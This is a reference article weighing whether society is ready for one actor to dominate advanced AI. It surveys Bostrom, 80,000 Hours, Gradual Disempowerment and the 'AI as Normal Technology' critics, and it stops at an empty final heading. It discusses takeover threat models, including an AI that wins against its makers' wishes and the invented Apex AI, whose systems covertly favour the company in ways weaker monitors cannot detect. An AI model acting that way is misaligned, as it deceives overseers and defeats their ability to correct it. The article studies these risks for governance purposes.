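# Whether society is ready for a winner-take-all outcome in advanced AI, and which institutions would have to exist first

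## What a winner-take-all outcome is, and what being ready would mean

In a winner-take-all outcome, a single actor gains a lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody else can close, and with it most of the profit or power that AI brings. The claim at issue is that society lacks the governance, law and culture to absorb such an outcome. People differ on what would count as winning and on what a society would need to have in place when it happened, so both need defining before the arguments are considered.

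A frontier developer, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A dominant developer is a frontier developer, whether a company or a state project, with a lead nobody else can close. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. In Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025), an interview for Time, Hassabis said AGI should have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Others in the industry require only that a system do economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

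Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement may speed up the next. The first developer to achieve it might pull away from the rest. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents already make engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet get better on their own.

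### Three kinds of winning

The most familiar kind of winner-take-all outcome is market dominance, in which one firm makes most of the sales. Sometimes this happens because the market is a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve at lower cost than two or more could. Nvidia already dominates the supply of AI chips, with 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Its dominance does not extend to owning the most capable AI models, which its customers train in competition with one another.

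A lasting monopoly of the best capabilities is different, because one developer has systems that nobody else can match but need not sell them. It could keep its best model in-house, use it for its own research, or give access to a single government, and market share figures would look normal. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is a small-scale example of how a developer can lead in capability without selling it. Hassabis recalled at Stanford, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), that most people had thought the problem was at least ten or twenty years from a solution. DeepMind solved it and put some 200 million predicted structures online for anyone to use, although by his account they would have been hugely valuable as a proprietary product. The parallel is imperfect because AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and publishing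 it gave away much of the lead as well as the market.

Publication can erode a lead in general-purpose AI too. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that such models were perhaps not quite as good as the best proprietary ones, but "pretty good". If they stay that close behind, no developer has a monopoly on capability, even if one dominates sales.

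Political dominance is the power to override governments and rivals. Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. They reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for cases in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly on AI capability meets at most the first of these three conditions.

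The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that monopoly to rule the world. Readers debated whether it could have in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One argued that an early attack on Soviet cities might have given America world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942 and had good air defences by 1945. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do so.

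Political dominance does not require leading the world in AI. A government could use fairly ordinary AI in its police and intelligence services to repress its own citizens, even if foreign companies made better models.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages high enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination", a definition repeated in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whether a technology gives its holder such an advantage depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler also has to survive the counter-attack.

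The phrase "and other advantages" matters. Readers in the 2014 group cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards and better technology. Others objected that the Spaniards also took leaders hostage, brought diseases to which they were immune, and gathered many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AGI could recruit allies too, perhaps as the strategic adviser to one side in a human war. If he is right, a technical lead too small to conquer anyone by itself could still become decisive in a divided world.

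Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it would have effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, and a moral code that everyone came to have reason to adopt and enforce. A singleton need not result from anyone's victory, and it could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

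A leader could turn its lead into a singleton by using its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. It might also choose not to. Forethought notes that the first project to build AGI could give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that the choice would belong to the project.

Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and he saw advantages in a good one, chiefly that it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that rival states fail to solve. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he wrote that a singleton is compatible both with many people shaping the future together and with narrow interests capturing it. A person can therefore oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. "Winner-take-all outcome" is a broader term than either of Bostrom's, because it also covers a company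 that takes most of the profit from AI and keeps its lead permanently while obeying the law.

### A winning company, a winning state, a winning machine

Forethought judges a private company that builds AGI less likely to end up as a de facto world government than a single government's project or an international consortium. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take control by force once the danger is plain. Paul Christiano made a similar point in the 2014 reading group, where he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin stealing the world's resources unpunished. Both arguments depend on the government noticing in time. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a more orderly relation, in which one or more corporations with shareholders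 in many countries develop AGI within a framework that government defines. A company could then lead in AGI without becoming a world government.

A winning state has no higher authority over it. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold components needed to make chips, and Forethought thinks credible threats like these might get them access to the leader's models. The winning state's citizens would have whatever control over it their constitution gave them, but the constitution would give foreigners none.

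The problem is different if the winner is an AI system rather than a company or state. Bostrom separates the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. A company or state that wins with obedient AI has solved the control problem, but everyone else still faces the political one. If the AI system itself wins against its makers' wishes, the control problem has not been solved, and rules written for chief executives and ministers will do little good.

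A winner-take-all outcome could also come about gradually, without anyone seizing power. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, described this possibility to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI. In his account, people would hand more and more of society over to AI decision-makers with wide discretion, and a handful of companies would determine how the AIs use it. An AI system would appear to be in charge, but much of the power would belong to the few employees who had shaped its character.

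### Four tests of readiness

The second half of the claim needs a yardstick, and the literature has no agreed one. The four tests below are this reference's own device. They ask whether society can do the following with a dominant developer:

- **See** what it does, including what it does with models it has not released.
- **Stop** it, in time and against its will, when it does something dangerous or unlawful.
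- **Correct or replace** it, so that bad leadership or a bad policy does not last as long as the technical lead does.
- **Share** in its gains, by a route that does not depend on the developer's continuing goodwill.

Governance capacity means having public bodies with the expertise, access and authority to act. It matters most directly for seeing and stopping. Access alone does not meet the first test, because inspectors must also be able to interpret what a model does. Legal capacity is needed for all four, since someone must have a duty to disclose, a court must be able to issue binding orders, and a tax or contract must transfer the money. One such contract is a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away a set share of its profits above a very high threshold.

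Cultural capacity is harder to define. Part of it is legitimacy, people's acceptance that whoever holds power has a right to it. Without legitimacy, a regulator's order to shut down a popular system might be lawful and still fail. Another part is a shared idea of what the gains are for. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that companies set out to build AGI without a vision of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI beings. He called that vision "just a void" and said he had no clue what such a society would look like either.

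The test of correction shows why the institutions would have to come first. Bostrom lists the outside pressures on states that go wrong today: competitors overtake them, neighbours intervene, their people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and better-run societies serve as a model for reform. None of these would work on a bad singleton, because there would be no other societies outside it. Any means of correcting it would already have to be part of it, as elections would be in a world republic. A winner whose dominance was only commercial would leave far more room for repair afterwards, so a society might be ready for a monopolist but not for a ruler.

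The tests could also give different results depending on which society is meant. Americans might be able to see, stop and replace an American developer while Kenyans and everyone else outside the United States could not.

### Who has said that society is unready

Hassabis made the best-known statement about society's readiness in April 2025. When Perrigo asked what kept him awake, he named international standards and cooperation as AGI approached, perhaps five to ten years off, and said, "I'm not sure society's quite ready for that yet." He also expected that a world of abundance would need a new political philosophy. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) dropped his hedge and put "Society's Not Ready" in its headline, in quotation marks. At Stanford a year later, he spoke more urgently, saying "We don't have long to prepare" in a conversation that McDowell published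 in June 2026. He also said that regulation as usually practised was too slow, and that it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit.

The same verdict appears in the title of a November 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*. The Institute lists moral lock-in and path dependence among the episode's subjects, both of which concern early choices that later generations cannot undo. Another podcast, Within Reason, titled the opening section of its interview with MacAskill "The World Isn't Ready for AGI".

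Late in 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported his post alongside other comments on advanced AI. Leo McKee-Reid, co-founder of an AI safety start-up, wrote that "we're extremely unprepared" for AI-enabled cyberattacks, bioterrorism or loss of control. He was responding to a London march against the risk of human extinction from AI, held the day before Wang's post. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's post but noted that it did not commit Meta to slowing down. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein did not think superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the people who control the software.

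Hassabis and Wang help to run companies that build the technology, and Hassabis wants the leading laboratories to inform whatever regulation follows, so they are also interested parties. Their warnings are mostly about AGI or superintelligence arriving at all, rather than about one actor winning, so it does not automatically follow that society is unready for a single winner. Bostrom argued that a developer with a large lead can pause for safety work without losing its place, but the leader in a close race cannot. By that reasoning, a society might cope worse with several evenly matched developers than with one well-supervised winner, though the four tests put that supervision in doubt.

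Nobody has won yet. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all build advanced models, and none has a lead that the others plainly cannot close. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the competition was probably the most ferocious there has ever been, with a race between the United States and China on top of the one between companies. He also said that the public can use pretty much what the frontier laboratories have only a few months later.

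## The case that society is not ready

If one developer did pull away from the rest, the people who call society unready expect the present restraints on power to stop working, even if every law stayed on the books. Several authors have each made part of this argument. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers and owners hold back today largely because they need many other people's labour, taxes, obedience and information.
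2. Advanced AI reduces that need.
3. A developer with a large enough lead gets most of the benefit, because nobody else has AI as good.
4. All this happens faster than law changes.
5. Society's present checks on power would therefore fail against a dominant developer.

### Why the powerful need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the dependence argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because none of these systems can run without people. Around 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. States need clerks, taxpayers and soldiers, and the paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly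 for the claim that this need pushed states towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence on people is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would weaken states' incentive to care about their people. States have come to care much more about their people over the past few centuries, and Drago and Laine list three possible causes: the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and the advantage a state gains from having free, prosperous and educated people. AI would add to the wealth and affect the ideas in complicated ways, but it would take away the advantage. Drago and Laine compare the result to the resource curse. Rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource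 instead of taxing their citizens' work, tend to treat ordinary people worse than countries with more varied economies do. A state that lived on income from AI would have the same incentives.

Norway fits this analogy poorly because it has a great deal of oil and its people live well. Drago and Laine describe their own best case as a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. The country had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, which suggests that institutions can survive a large, easy income if they are already strong when it arrives. This supports the claim that the checks have to come first, although it is evidence against the claim that they must fail.

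### The checks one by one

Five existing checks are relevant to the four tests of readiness. The press helps people see what the powerful do. Workers can stop them by striking, and soldiers and officials can stop them by refusing to obey. Elections let voters replace them, and taxation gives the public a share.

A strike works because the employer cannot do without the strikers for long. An employer who could replace them with AI systems would lose little by waiting. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage this way, and they make a similar point about people who refuse to work in harmful industries, which could use AI instead. Boycotts would also weaken as consumers' share of spending fell. Today, anyone running a large project has to convince many workers that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes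 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

Governments rely on taxes from people's work, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. If AI companies came to pay most of the tax, that reason would weaken, and governments would have a new reason to please the companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution, the obvious remedy for lost wages, would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

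Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, so it cannot treat the population it recruits from too badly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. Drago and Laine are less sure whether automation would make a coup easier. Fewer people would have to go along with it, but programmers could write limits on the use of force into the weapons, and these might hold better than the customs of a human army. Much would then depend on who wrote the limits and who could change them.

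Rulers have also needed people to tell them what is going on. AI could do much of this work, and Amodei expects that a surveillance system will be able to infer the most private details of citizens' lives from widely available data. He adds that American law already lets the government buy such data in bulk from private companies.

The public might learn less about powerful people and organisations, even as the state gathered more information on citizens. Investigative reporting relies on insiders who talk and on readers who can judge what they are told. A developer that had replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer insiders. If people also relied on its systems for news and advice, its critics would have to reach the public partly through its own products. Nobody yet knows how much difference this would make, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people's defences against persuasion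 may already be quite good.

Elections fit the dependence argument least well. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and many democracies pay generous pensions to retired people, who still vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that elections might continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft the laws and explain what the law is. 80,000 Hours adds that in a fast-changing economy elections may happen too rarely to have much influence. Both are plausible, but neither follows from voters losing their jobs. Elections also need officials to count the votes and security forces to accept the result, so the greater danger is probably that those other checks fail first.

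### Three routes and an invented company

80,000 Hours describes three ways a small group could come to make all the important decisions about the future. One is a power grab, in which the group uses AI to take over an existing institution, for instance because military systems obey an official rather than the law. The group would need few human supporters. But seizing one government would not give it control of the world, because no single government makes all the important decisions today.

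Another route is economic, in which a company or country becomes rich enough to buy influence over institutions or bypass them. In the extreme case, which 80,000 Hours calls speculative, it might outgrow the rest of the world combined. The remaining route is what 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Secrecy and deliberate persuasion could cause this, but so could the speed of events, or AI advisers that favour their makers' interests without anyone having planned it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which route matters most. 80,000 Hours worries especially about combinations, because wealth buys political influence and a confused public is slow to object.

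80,000 Hours made up a company called Apex AI to show how the routes might combine. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that matches human scientists at AI research. Rivals, including some in China, follow within months. The American government is afraid of falling behind China, so it puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

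By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is dropped. Apex's systems have been quietly favouring Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect it. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated. Apex's executives could seize control of the council but do not need to, because their systems already shape every major decision.

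80,000 Hours offers this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. Apex begins with a lead of only a few months. The government makes it dominant by merging the industry out of fear of a foreign rival, then running the merged industry on Apex's products. The president keeps the legal power to block the merger throughout, but no longer has any source of advice independent of the company under review.

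### How far policy lags

Amodei argues that the American political system moves too slowly to keep up with AI. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time, he argues, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI powerful enough to do the work of a nation of experts. He welcomed policymakers' first steps but worried that they were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

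Slow procedure is only part of his explanation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were not yet visible enough for anyone to know what a good law should require, and that an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. A faster legislature would have had the same problem. For that reason, Anthropic at first supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests. By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models.

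He is an interested party, since his diagnosis helps make the case for rules that his company drafted. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support its policy plans. Some of his conclusions go against that interest, though, because the rules would bind Anthropic too and he worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either companies or governments. He also reports that public concern and clearer evidence of risk have made policymakers unusually willing to act, so the lag seems less permanent than the Treebeard comparison suggests.

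MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more general argument about speed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

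People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the past century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed procedures add to the delay. During the Covid pandemic, an American regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that work on some arrangements, such as agreements to share power after AGI, has to start before rapid progress begins. A developer that already knew it had won would have much less reason to sign such an agreement. All of this depends on AI being able to do researchers' work, and they expect slower progress in fields that need expensive experiments, such as drug development.

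### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

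Power centralisation came fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which each scored 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies added no new safeguards against AI risks, and at 11% with practical and cost-effective safeguards. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, and only the weapons and cyberattacks category was chosen more often. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

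These figures do not give the probability of a winner-take-all outcome. The study defined power centralisation broadly enough to include unequal sharing of AI's benefits, and it counted both a financial loss of more than $100 billion and global democratic collapse as catastrophic. An expert worried about a handful of very rich companies could therefore have given a high rating without expecting any one of them to win.

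The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. There is no historical record of AI-driven power concentration to check the estimates against. These problems make the estimates weak evidence of how large the danger is, although the study is good evidence that informed people take it seriously.

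### Is the winner the right target?

Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine reach much the same conclusion without assuming that anybody wins. Companies and states hand work to AI because their rivals do, and those that hold out fall behind. This could happen even if nobody plots a takeover and every AI system does exactly what its users ask. Drago and Laine describe how a large firm might first hire fewer junior staff, then stop replacing those who leave, and later lay off managers as well, until AI does nearly all the work. In a note to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of part of their series, Laine wrote that his main concern was humanity's collective position rather than inequality between people.

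Kulveit and colleagues argue that government, business and culture may not keep each other in line, because influence between them can work in either direction. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same.

On this view, breaking up a dominant developer would not restore people's leverage, because ten competing AI companies could need workers as little as one does. Competition might make things worse. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe at a July 2025 workshop, argued that technological competition can press states into reducing protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell responded with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare survives under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The Schwartz Reisman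 Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports both talks. Duvenaud, who helped convene the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected after AGI. If competition is what excludes people, a single winner could choose to include them, because it would have no rival to keep up with.

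A winner would also have no rival to keep it in check. If it gained so much power that nobody could challenge it, no outside pressure could correct it, and 80,000 Hours adds that AI could carry on a dictator's values after the dictator had died. Where several developers remain, customers can switch, and outsiders can use one company's models to check another's. A gradual decline in people's influence would also leave traces, such as a falling share of income going to labour, while people still had time to respond. In both cases the underlying problem is that those in power would no longer depend on other people, but a winner could make that happen faster and make it much harder to reverse. The remedies also differ, because competition law would do little to halt a gradual decline shared by every company, and paying everyone an income would do little to prevent a coup.

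The two scenarios may differ little in practice. Drago and Laine expect a few players to control AI in any case: the laboratories, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity.

### The weakest premise

Whether any developer will gain a lasting lead is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours itself lists reasons why power might stay spread out, including that automated AI research might speed itself up only a little. These reasons make a winner-take-all outcome seem less likely, but they do not show that society is ready for one.

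The premise about speed is the weakest. It assumes that most people will lose their leverage before they use it to change the rules, but people usually resist when they see a loss coming. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise for and against it. They can also react to something that has not happened yet, as bank customers do when a rumour of failure starts a run.

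Jedlička's objection leaves room for a bad outcome. He expects that the approach of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, and he uses historical comparisons to show that opposition is likely, not that it succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion against any such effort. Both may be right about the forces involved and still disagree about which would act sooner.

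A developer could have by far the best AI model in the world while it still relied on people to build its data centres and keep the power on, and while its government still relied on human soldiers. Drago and Laine think robots that can do general physical work are further off than AGI, and they name regulation, union pressure and high costs among the things that could slow automation in offices. While developers and governments still needed people, strikes, taxes and refusals to obey would keep much of their force.

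No one knows how long the period would last. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. However long the period lasted, people would have to recognise it for what it was and use it to build new checks. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working specifically on the risk that AI will concentrate power.

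## The case that existing institutions will cope

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, think people will have much more time to respond to AI than the pessimists expect. They published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and still defend it in their newsletter of the same name (2026). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can govern it with improved versions of existing institutions.

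Two further arguments are that AI models are becoming too similar for anyone to control the market, and that a single winner would threaten too many powerful people for them to let it happen.

### From invention to everyday use

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a laboratory result to a social effect into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. First researchers invent language models, then a company builds a code editor on top of one, then individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually software adapts to each person.

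Each stage has its own causes of delay. Researchers need data, computing power and sometimes real-world trials, and they tend to crowd around popular ideas. Products take time because a model that usually works may still fail too often to be trusted. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability lags. Prospect magazine gives two of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis often fail in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

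In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asked whether more capable models might instead transfer what they had learned in fields where data is easy to collect. The answer matters because a model that was already competent when deployed would skip the slowest part of the process.

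Users and organisations cause the remaining delays. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology that diffusion depends on how many people use it, how much and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Institutions can be even slower. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

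Some barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Use of thinking models in ChatGPT rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. A hospital would still have to rewrite its procedures, but better products can remove the need for people to learn a new tool.

If AI spreads slowly, a lead in invention is worth less than it seems. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) argues that no country could keep its methods secret for long, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI, mostly in private companies. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries benefit from a general-purpose technology mainly by using it well, whoever invented it. They think America's real advantage over China is in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which no country can build quickly.

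AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that there are strict speed limits on progress. AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Capability belongs to the AI system, but people decide how much power to give it. Proving an unsolved theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials or directing experiments also requires someone to give the system access and authority. An AI system might know everything a medical researcher knows and still be unable to do the job, because society does not let AI run large experiments on people. The system could not remove that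 limit by improving its own design.

This is a good reply to the fear that a capable enough machine would automatically take charge. It is less reassuring about a dominant developer, whose managers could give their own systems a lot of power inside the company without asking anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan list concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests. They recommend resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which they think often requires making powerful AI more widely available. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of restricting dangerous capabilities to a few actors, partly because it would increase market concentration.

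In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was a normal technology. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that year in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A dominant developer that used its best model for its own research or for cyber operations would not have to wait either.

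They also agreed that the American government is bad at ordinary policymaking, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. Both camps want transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. They therefore claim only that normal institutions could cope if governments invested in them.

### Interchangeable models and several suppliers

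Grogan's preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that competition has already ruled out a single winner among the companies that make models. It calls models "interchangeable inference engines". Developers train them mostly on public internet text, which any team can collect, with techniques described in published reports. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a reasoning model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Nine months earlier, Amodei had projected that a frontier training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

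Customers can also leave easily. Grogan argues that switching from one company's model to another's takes an afternoon, whereas moving a large organisation's data between cloud providers is slow and expensive. He expects the profits to go to firms that hold private data, fit AI into work such as medicine or finance, and have earned trust through years of reliable service. Similarly, railway companies built the tracks, but the grain traders and manufacturers who used them accumulated the wealth. The argument depends on rivals staying close behind the leader, and it would fail if one developer found a method that nobody else could copy.

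Governments have their own reason to want several suppliers, because a government with only one could not credibly threaten to switch. In February 2026, the United States excluded Anthropic from federal work after a dispute over limits on military use. The next day, it reached an agreement with OpenAI that contained much the same limits. Grogan interprets this as a strategy to stop any one company from gaining a near-monopoly.

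He infers the strategy from these dealings and cites no policy document that sets it out. A quarrel between officials and one company could have had the same result, and excluding a leading supplier leaves the government with fewer to choose from. The motive is still plausible, but it competes with the fear of China that, in the Apex AI story, led officials to merge the industry.

Even if a government kept its suppliers in competition, the public might benefit little. Grogan expects a permanent, classified branch of AI with capabilities that "the public ecosystem cannot see, measure, or govern". Officials would keep their leverage over developers, but citizens would find it harder to see what either group was doing.

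### Those who would lose

A developer close to winning would threaten many people who already have money or authority. According to Grogan, Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic. Each stands to lose if the other's partner wins, so each has a reason to keep funding its own partner. Nvidia sells chips to all the developers and would have much less bargaining power with a single buyer.

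Some companies are already organising against dependence on closed models. In July 2026, after an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had required limits on the American models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of their release. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort for open-source models. That is consistent with the argument that existing institutions will cope, which expects rivals to act out of self-interest.

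Courts and campaigners have restrained central control of a technology before. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions. More recently, opposition to California's AI safety bill united self-interested companies with scholars who thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers on AGI for treating human institutions as clutter that the technology will clear away.

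Officials have their own reasons to resist a private winner. Grogan argues that no government has let a private company set its own terms for governing a technology with major military uses, citing nuclear power, space launch, telecommunications and encryption. Encryption fits his argument poorly, because he accepts that the government lost the practical fight once the software had spread beyond its reach. It is also a poor precedent for restraining a dominant developer, which could keep its best model on its own computers.

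People with a motive to resist the likely winner may still act too late or prefer to join it. Rival firms can sell themselves to the winning company, and officials can take it over instead of breaking it up, which would make the state the winner. The veto points that Kapoor and Narayanan complain about would obstruct anyone who tried to seize power by passing laws. But a company can gain a technical lead without a new law, while those who want to restrain it may need one.

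### Adoption, revenue and withheld models in 2026

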